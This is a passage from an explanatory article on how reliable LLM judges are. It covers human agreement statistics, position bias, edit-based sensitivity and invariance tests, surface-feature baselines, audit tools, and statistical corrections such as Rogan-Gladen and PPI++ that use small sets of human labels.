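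Norman and colleagues ran their much larger comparison of 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes, 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer rather than the one people preferred. The table shows kappa for seven of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets. The last column is the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

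| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Changed after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 36.7% |
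| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) | 19.6% |

All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B dropped 15 places from one to the other, and MiniMax M2.7 rose 12. The MT-Bench ranks mean little because fifth and 17th place are only 0.035 apart, and each kappa has a standard error of at least 0.014 by a rough calculation. But Llama did perform poorly on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer in only 66% of pairs and guessing would give 50%. A judge can therefore predict people's preferences about as well as other judges do and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

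The order effects described earlier can be strong even in judges that reliably repeat their verdicts, and they grow on harder questions. Across the 17 judges given the swap test, the average share of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. This is consistent with judges relying on position when they can't identify the right answer.

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeated runs, a swap test, and at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They also recommend using kappa or alpha as the main measure of agreement instead of raw agreement.

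### Checking the gap between raw agreement and kappa

The study's main argument for that last recommendation is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

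A chance agreement of 0.69 is too high. Chance agreement is 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. To reach 0.69 with two labels, both raters would have to favor the same label, each using it about 81% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

The gap between the paper's raw agreement of 0.849 and its kappa of 0.511 is so large because the two figures describe different sets of comparisons. By the paper's definitions, raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa covers all three labels. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.67, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included. With two balanced labels, raw agreement of 0.849 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. On the same comparisons, the gap between raw agreement and kappa would therefore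 be about 15 or 16 points instead of 34. The paper attributes the whole gap to chance agreement. It says that when chance agreement is one-third, raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but the kappa formula gives 0.70 to 0.78.

The JudgeBench figures for a few judges have a similar problem. Most of the pairs of raw agreement and kappa imply chance agreement between 0.50 and 0.54, as expected with two labels. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.964 and kappa of 0.841 imply 0.77. It may have returned some ties or unusable verdicts that counted only towards kappa. If so, its accuracy over all the response pairs was closer to 92% than 96%.

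Kappa is still the better headline figure, but readers should check that it covers the same cases as the raw agreement reported with it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) recommends that reports state how many verdicts were readable and how the evaluator handled ties.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies with kappas between 0.59 and 0.88. It suggests that one study had a kappa of only 0.59, despite raw agreement of 0.80, because one label dominated. But those two figures imply chance agreement of 0.51, about what two equally common labels would produce, so they don't show that one label dominated.

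### When people disagree with one another

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how well people agreed with each other on 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had judged, and found an alpha of 0.478. Haldar and Hockenmaier's alpha isn't exactly comparable with Norman and colleagues' kappas, because it treats a tie as closer to a win than a loss is. Even so, the best judges, with kappas of about 0.5, seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. That would also explain why all 21 judges scored so similarly on MT-Bench, since a more capable judge can't score much higher than one that already predicts votes as well as the noise in them allows.

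Agreement among human raters varies widely between datasets. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, Yang, Hou and Yang found that the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people. On Judge's Verdict, a set of answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.620 and people reached 0.562.

A judge can have a higher agreement rate than two people have with each other without being better than a person. Suppose each person gives the group's consensus verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A judge as good as one of them matches the consensus 90% of the time, so it would look better than people if the evaluator compared that 90% with the 82%.

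*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its LLM judge with labels combined from five experts, and the experts with one another. The judge's kappa with the combined labels was 0.77 on whether a model had recalled a law from memory, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Comparing the judge with individual experts is fairer, and those kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, so the judge still agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

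### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which an LLM decides whether answers to medical questions meet the criteria in a rubric. OpenAI also published 29,511 such decisions, each labeled by two to five physicians, so that others can test graders. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that builds clinical language models, used them to test Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. The grader's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians against their colleagues. The grader therefore did as well as a physician, but random guessing would score about 0.5 or less, so both were closer to guessing than to perfect agreement.

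*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, got a different result when it checked English-language graders on 52 of the same conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. On the Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 rubric items, a kappa of 0.512. Each physician agreed much more with the final, adjudicated labels (F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898) than with the other physician (0.756). But those labels were partly the physicians' own, so the higher scores are weak evidence of either physician's accuracy.

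Human-level agreement also doesn't make two graders interchangeable. MeditronFO's team compared their grader's scores for gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's published scores, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader. Their grader scored the model 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench. On the full benchmark and its hard subset, it scored the model higher at low reasoning effort than GPT-4.1 had at high effort. No single adjustment could correct both differences, so the team compared models only when the same grader had scored them.

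### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Human raters sometimes disagree because they make mistakes and sometimes because the question allows more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the second case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Evaluators usually make each rater choose one option, then combine the choices into a single label that they treat as correct.

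Suppose raters must mark a sarcastic comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and every rater thinks both labels are reasonable. If 80% pick "not toxic", a judge that picks "toxic" disagrees with 80% of the raters, although all of them consider its label reasonable. "Toxic" is also the right label if a website wants to hide any comment that most users could reasonably call toxic. The usual test would still favor a judge that resolves ambiguity the way people do when they have to choose.

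Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option, and then comparing the judge with the whole spread of ratings. In an early version of the paper, they had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

LLM judges may agree with one another on questions that divide people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three LLMs marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam essay questions. The average weighted kappa was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between LLMs. Most of the difference came from three answers that raised a point the marking rules did not settle. Without those answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs. High agreement among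 LLM judges may therefore mean only that they interpret an open question the same way.

### Expert and lay raters

The choice of raters can change the result more than the choice of judge. SummEval is a set of machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowd workers rated on four qualities. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.798 for factual consistency but only 0.398 for relevance. The crowd workers' alpha was about 0.5 for every quality, but agreement between the two groups never exceeded 0.247. The crowd workers' ratings also had similar distributions for all four qualities, so they may have been rating their general impression of each summary.

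In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of human raters affects the apparent quality of LLM judges. They estimated each summary's quality from the marks of seven LLM judges and, separately, from people's marks. Using the same LLM marks each time, the rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.408 when the human raters included both experts and crowd workers, and 0.688 when they were all experts.

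Cong and colleagues also looked for cases that were hard to judge. They predicted each mark from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the difficulty of scoring well on that criterion, and counted a case as hard if its marks differed greatly from the predictions. With a larger panel of 17 LLMs, 75% of factual-consistency cases were hard for the LLMs and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Across all cases, the rank correlation between human and LLM difficulty was only 0.089. An evaluator who has people review only the cases that people find hard would therefore miss many of the cases where the LLMs' marks are erratic.

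### Agreement across repeated runs

An LLM judge's agreement with people is limited if its verdicts on the same answers change from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges three times each, with identical prompts and a normal amount of randomness (a temperature of 0.6). On MT-Bench, alpha across the runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. The judges were more consistent on SummaC, where they only had to decide whether a summary contradicted its source, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 respectively.

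Norman and colleagues' judges scored 0.89 to 0.99 on the same kind of test with MT-Bench. The judges were mostly different models, but running them at temperature 0 probably accounts for much of the difference in scores. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

Turning off randomness makes a judge repeatable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of running each judge on SummaC, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

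| Judge | Single run, average and standard deviation | Majority of three runs | No randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 imitation | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Removing randomness from the judge lowered performance by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no larger than the usual variation between runs. The paper concludes that removing randomness hurts performance, but a more cautious reading is that it makes little difference to accuracy and hides the judge's uncertainty, because a judge that would otherwise vary between two verdicts now always gives the same one.

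A majority vote over repeated runs gained 1 to 2.5 points. Voting helps only to the extent that the runs make different mistakes, and often they don't. Yang, Hou and Yang tested Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is superficially appealing. Going from one vote to five raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it made nearly the same errors each time.

A judge's verdicts may depend on trivial details of the prompt's wording, which repeating the same prompt can't reveal. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* by rerunning the judge with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms in the prompt. They then fit a statistical model that separates the quality of the outputs from the effect of the prompt, and compare the judge with people only if its scores are stable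 across versions of the prompt. A judge that fails this test may agree well with people under one wording and badly under another.

### Answers the judge could not have produced

Zheng and colleagues' math examples showed that a judge can misgrade a problem it can solve. Grading is harder still when the judge can't solve the problem, because it has no answer of its own to check against. JudgeBench measures part of this difficulty, and judges' scores on it have risen quickly. In Norman and colleagues' tests, raw agreement with the correct labels was 66.7% for GPT-4o (released May 2024), 75.1% for GPT-4.1 (April 2025), 81.2% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers turned off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may understate what the newer models can do.

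Smaller open models have improved too. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives each judge two JudgeBench scores, and Qwen 3.6-27B scored 90.9 and 87.0. Scores still depend on the setup, since the larger Kimi-K3 scored 93.5 and 80.5. The earlier finding that LLM judges do little better than guessing on hard questions of correctness now applies mainly to older and smaller models.

These scores show that judges can grade more problems than before, but not that they can grade problems they can't solve. JudgeBench is from 2024, and the best models of 2026 can probably solve most of its problems, in which case they can grade by comparing each answer with their own. Suppose a judge can solve 90% of the problems in a test and picks the right answer on 98% of those, but guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93%, even though its verdicts on the unsolved problems are no better than chance.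 A judge might also do well on some unsolved problems because the correct answers look different from the wrong ones.

To check how well a judge grades answers to problems it can't solve, an evaluator can have the judge attempt each test problem first, then report its grading accuracy separately for the problems it got wrong. This requires labels from an answer key, a program or experts who can solve the problems. If the human raters can't solve them either, they and the judge may agree only because the same answer looks convincing to both.

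## Testing whether verdicts change when quality changes

A judge can agree with human raters because it detects the same faults they do, or because it responds to something easier to measure, such as length, that tends to accompany the answers they prefer. An evaluator can tell which by editing answers and having the judge grade them again. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect quality, such as adding bullet points, but change after a small edit that lowers quality, such as swapping a correct dose for a wrong one. Most bias tests use only the first kind of edit, and large audits such as Norman and colleagues' cover agreement, consistency and bias.

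Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a number for each half of the test:

S (invariance) = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R (sensitivity to change) = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

R differs from the sensitivity of a pass/fail test. A grader that passes everything has a pass/fail sensitivity of 1 but an R of 0.

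R is the share of damaging edits that change a grader's verdict, and S is the share of harmless edits that leave it unchanged. A grader that never changes its verdict has an R of 0 and an S of 1, so it would get a perfect score on any test of consistency or formatting bias. A grader that changes its verdict after every edit has an R of 1 and an S of 0. Both graders are useless, and both average 0.5, so evaluators need to report R and S separately. They also need to compare R with 1 − S, the rate at which harmless edits change the verdict. If R is 0.30 and S is 0.70, the grader changes its verdict no more often after damaging edits than after harmless ones, such as new formatting.

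### Edits to scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges detect scientific claims that go further than their evidence. Suppose the evidence supports "the drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis". Changing "adults with arthritis" to "adults" widens the claim's scope. Deleting "may" makes the claim stronger without changing its scope.

One model wrote the edits, a model from a second family checked that the facts had not changed, and the judges came from other families. Three people then read each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Using a model for this decision would have spoiled the test by keeping only the edits that models detect easily. In an early version, the checking model rejected all 12 of the strength edits it examined, each time classifying the change in wording as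 unimportant.

The raters confirmed 246 of 288 damaging edits but only 96 of 190 harmless ones. Harmless edits that add length were especially hard to write, because padding such as "as is well known" asserts something that the evidence may not show. The researchers filtered out such phrases, but the raters still disagreed about whether extra detail changed a claim, so the study dropped both kinds of lengthening edit.

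Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. Without this limit, a judge could raise its R simply by changing its verdict more often. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges therefore correctly kept their verdicts after about 95 in 100 harmless edits, but also kept them after about 68 in 100 damaging ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

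| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighboring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
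| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal style | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

Judges detected edits that broadened a claim more often than edits that strengthened one, with an average R of 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. All seven judges showed this difference, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. The researchers had expected beforehand that judges would miss strength edits because a deleted hedge leaves no word behind. The results fit that explanation poorly, since judges often missed added intensifiers, which do leave a word behind, and detected missing conditions fairly well. Another possibility is that judges don't penalize confidence, much as the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones.

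### How far the result generalizes

The study covers one kind of quality, overclaiming, in English and with mostly small or inexpensive judges. It pools its four subject areas into one figure. The R of 0.319 for overclaiming may not hold for arithmetic errors or missing steps. The abstract reports that pressure to be accurate moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but the researchers had not run that experiment.

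Judges' verdicts change much more reliably after severe damage, such as the heavy truncation in Soumik's study, than after minor damage. R therefore means little without a description of the edits used to measure it.

Small errors in long documents are hard to detect, even for stronger judges. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, tested judges of research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write reports. The researchers planted one error in the record of an agent's steps or in its final report, and two annotators checked the damaged versions. The judges then scored each original and its damaged version separately, and got credit only if the original scored strictly higher.

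| Where the error was | Pairs | Best judge | Accuracy | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | gpt-oss-120b | 45.7% | 19.3% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% | 35.0% |

The models tested included leading ones from the first half of 2026, though newer models may do better. The accuracies are hard to interpret because a tie counts as a miss. A judge that always gives both versions the same score gets 0%, and one that scores at random without ties gets about 50%. An accuracy of 55% could mean that the judge detected 55% of the errors and tied on the rest, or that it never tied and did little better than guessing.

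The same ambiguity affects the study's main remedy, which is to have the judge score each step or passage separately. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 24.1% to 55.4% on agents' reasoning and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. Looking at one passage at a time probably makes local errors easier to detect, but adding up many scores also makes ties rarer. If Gemini had tied on 60% of the reasoning pairs, breaking those ties at random would have added 30 percentage points to its accuracy. Counting how often the damaged version scored higher, or testing a set of harmless edits, would separate the two effects. Scoring the whole document worked better for some errors that no single passage reveals, such as drifting off topic.

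### Changing the rule instead of the answer

An evaluator can also keep the answer fixed and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the rubric criteria, so each verdict should have switched between "met" and "not met". The verdict switched for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. This suggests that the judge based its verdicts largely on something other than the stated criterion, such as a general impression of the answer.

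The test works only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither, so the verdict should stay the same. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but some of the unchanged verdicts may still have been correct.

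Adding other rules to the prompt is a harmless change, since an answer that breaks a rule still breaks it when the list is longer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges often fail this test. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the rule. Judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and in every model tested the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Further training and clearer rules reliably helped, but prompts that imposed structured reasoning did not. An evaluator should therefore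 measure S and R with the full prompt that the judge will use.

### Labels that surface features can predict

A judge with a low R can still score well on agreement if the labels follow surface features. Chen and colleagues measured how closely they do by training simple classifiers on several public label sets. One used only the length of each answer, another used counts of features such as digits, punctuation and hedging words, and a third used short strings of characters. Each took both answers from a pair outside its training data and predicted which one was labelled as preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

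| Label set | Source of the labels | Best surface classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

The paper reports a range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but that range comes from only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no pairs to predict.

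These results show that a judge could reach 67% agreement on MT-Bench without assessing whether an answer is right. They don't prove that the labels are wrong. People may vote for longer answers because they are more complete, and short strings of characters carry some of the wording as well as the style. The classifiers also learned patterns specific to each set. In the two cases where the researchers could train on one set and test on another, agreement beyond chance was only 0.11 and 0.16.

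Suppose an evaluator has 100 pairs, and surface features point to the preferred answer in 67 of them. Two judges each agree with the labels on 75 pairs:

| | Surface features point to the preferred answer (67 pairs) | Surface features point to the other answer (33 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A agrees | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Judge B agrees | 62 | 13 | 75 |

Judge A is right about three-quarters of the time, both on pairs where surface features help and on pairs where they mislead. Judge B is right on 93% of the first group and 39% of the second, which is worse than guessing. The two judges are right equally often overall, so the evaluator has to report the groups separately to show the difference.

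The surface classifier also gives a better baseline than guessing. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people agreed with each other on 81% of MT-Bench votes, excluding ties. That is 31 points above guessing but only about 14 above the surface classifier. Chen and colleagues call the gap between human agreement and the best surface classifier "validation power", and measure it after correcting for chance. If the gap is near zero, even a high agreement score for a judge is no evidence that it assesses quality.

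Controlling for one surface feature may let graders succeed by favoring its opposite. RewardBench's developers tried to stop graders from doing well by choosing longer answers, and Chen and colleagues describe the control as keeping the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. In the released data, the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so the control did not hold for every pair. Choosing the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time, so a reward model that had learned to favor brevity would beat guessing. RM-Bench, whose labels were the hardest to predict, instead varies style within the test by including each pair at three levels of style.

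### Running the test

Suppose a company uses a judge to pass or fail food-safety advice on whether it is accurate and safe. A user asks about eating cooked rice left out overnight, and the chatbot replies:

"Don't eat it. Cooked rice can contain bacteria that multiply at room temperature. Refrigerate leftovers within two hours. Reheating may not make the rice safe, because some of the toxins survive heat."

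The evaluator makes six versions of one answer, each with one change, and then makes the same kinds of edits to 49 other answers. The last column gives invented results for all 50.

| Edit | Version of the rice answer | Correct verdict | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Puts each sentence in a bullet point | Pass | 2 of 50 |
| Order | Moves the refrigeration advice to the end | Pass | 4 of 50 |
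| Paraphrase | "Put leftovers in the fridge within two hours" | Pass | 3 of 50 |
| Wrong number | "Refrigerate leftovers within twelve hours" | Fail | 40 of 50 |
| Reversed advice | "Reheating makes the rice safe, because no toxins survive heat" | Fail | 38 of 50 |
| Overstatement | "Cooked rice always contains bacteria that multiply" | Fail | 12 of 50 |

The harmless edits changed 9 of 150 verdicts, so S is 0.94. The damaging edits changed 90 of 150, so R is 0.60. But R is 0.80 for wrong numbers and 0.24 for overstatement, so the overall figure depends on the mix of edits. The company could use this judge to look for dangerous storage times, though it misses about a fifth of them. It should not use the judge to decide which of two chatbots overstates less.

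The test can mislead if the evaluator doesn't screen the original answers and check the edits. Both people and the judge should pass the original answers, because if the judge already fails an answer, damaging it can't change the verdict from pass to fail. People who don't know which version is the original should confirm that each edit had its intended effect. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of what happens inside biased judges, raters checked 500 pairs in which a model had made an answer wordier or changed its emotional tone. They rated whether the edits had preserved the facts, reasoning, completeness and overall quality.

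The evaluator should also grade each original twice. If 5% of verdicts change without any edit, most of the 6% that changed after harmless edits is random variation. With fifty answers, the 0.24 for overstatement has a margin of error of about 0.12. The margin for the combined figure is wider than it would be for 150 independent edits, because the three edits to each answer share that answer's peculiarities. Chen and colleagues account for this by resampling whole answers together with all their edits.

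Almost any edit moves a reward model's score slightly, so the evaluator can compare the drop after each damaging edit with the spread of changes after harmless ones. With a pairwise judge, the evaluator shows the original and edited versions together, in both orders. A tie or an even split is correct for harmless edits, and the original should win against a damaged version.

### Tools from RAND and Google

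RAND, a US research nonprofit, offers free software that automates much of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software has an LLM write new versions of graded answers. Some versions change only the spacing, wording or length, so the verdict should stay the same. In the "label flip" test, the new version clearly breaks the rubric, so the verdict should change. The software also repeats identical requests to the judge, writes answers for each level of a marking scale, and edits the records of AI agents' actions to add or repair a violation. A person can accept, correct or reject each version before it goes to the judge.

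The published trial is too small to rank judges. On records of agents handling harmful requests, three judges each gave the correct verdict on 14 of 16 cases edited to break the rubric, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11, a gap that could easily be chance. The other tests used about ten items each, so one verdict moves a result by about 10 percentage points. Results also depend on how the judges are scored. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only 40% of paraphrased essays, yet its marks on the essay benchmark were off by an average of 0.34 points.

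The human check proved necessary in the trial. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records edited to break the rubric, mainly because safety training limited what the editing model would write. The label-flip test uses obvious violations, so a judge that passes it may still miss changes as small as a deleted "may".

On October 30, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's audit method has three parts. Teams grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. They compare the judge with human experts using statistics that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. They also use several judges, either giving each a single criterion or having at least two models grade the same output and looking for disagreements.

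The correction for chance would detect a judge that passes everything, but Lagonsin's account includes no test with damaging edits. A judge that follows surface features could repeat its verdicts consistently, agree well with labels that follow the same features, and match a second model with the same weakness. Chen and colleagues predict that panels and repeated voting will raise S without raising R, though they have not yet tested this. A team using Google's method could test for this weakness by adding a few dozen damaged answers that people have checked.

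## Correcting results with a small set of human labels

An evaluator can correct a judge's pass rate for its errors after people have labeled a few hundred of the outputs that it graded.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time. Its judge passes 90% of the right answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of the wrong ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 540 of the 600 right ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 66%. In general,

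pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Grading more answers brings the pass rate closer to 66%, not to the true figure of 60%. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval is 63% to 69%, which excludes the true figure. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates grading systems at 21 levels of accuracy. At all but a few levels, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy.

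The direction of the error depends on how accurate the system is. This judge overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time, because it wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails. At 75% the two kinds of mistake cancel, and above that the judge understates accuracy. For example, a system that is right 95% of the time would get a pass rate of 87%.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the equation for accuracy:

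accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula treats the human labels as correct, so any noise in those labels counts as error by the judge.

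### How precise the corrected figure is

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the numerator. A 3-point error in the pass rate becomes 5 points when J is 0.6 and 30 points when J is 0.1.

The evaluator also has to estimate the error rates, which adds uncertainty. Write θ for accuracy, p for the pass rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If the judge grades n unlabeled outputs, and people label m₁ good ones and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

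[p(1 − p)/n + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

A larger n shrinks only the first term. The table applies the formula to the example system, assuming people label 200 randomly chosen answers (120 right and 80 wrong) and the judge alone grades another 1,000. The last row is for PPI++, a method explained below.

| Method | Figure it gives on average | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
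| Judge's pass rate | 66% | 3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 60% | 10 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 7 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | 6 points |

The corrected figure is less precise than the average of the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected figure would be more precise than such an average, assuming unlimited judged outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even for a system that is right half the time, which is the most favorable case. When both are 90%, the corrected figure is more precise for systems that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

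None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Noise in the Arena votes probably explains part of the difference.

Evaluators can get more from the same number of labels by choosing which answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers to see which kind the judge misgrades more often. Most of the remaining labels then go to that kind, or to whichever kind is more common in the system's output. Choosing which answers to label matters most when the system is very accurate. If a system is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers contains only about ten wrong ones, too few to measure the judge's specificity with any precision.

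Uncertainty about a judge's error rates matters most when the result must support a guarantee. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for claims such as "this system fails less than 10% of the time". The example judge would fail 16% of the outputs of a system that fails exactly 10% of the time, so to pass, a system's judged failure rate must be below 16% by a margin that covers the uncertainty. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, the paper's formula lowers the threshold to about 10.7%, and a system has an even chance of passing only if its true failure rate is about 1%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a system with a true failure rate of 9% would have an even chance. The paper calls this difference the oracle gap. Testing with the 100 human labels alone would give an even chance to a system that fails about 5% of the time, so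 using this judge would make certification harder.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction starts from the judge's figure and uses human labels to repair it. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. Its improved version, PPI++, is

estimate = average human label + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled outputs − pass rate on labeled outputs)

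Suppose people label 200 answers and find 63% correct. The judge passes 69% of the same answers but 66% of the 1,000 unlabeled ones. The judge's errors affect both pass rates in the same way, so the 3-point difference suggests that the labeled sample was slightly easier than usual. With λ at 0.5, the estimate becomes 63% + 0.5 × (66% − 69%) = 61.5%.

The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Software calculates it from the labeled sample to minimize the estimate's variance, and the best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate becomes the average of the human labels. When J is low, PPI++ therefore loses its advantage over using the human labels alone, but its estimate doesn't become unstable as the Rogan-Gladen estimate does. The original version of the method fixed λ at 1, which can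 add noise when the judge is poor.

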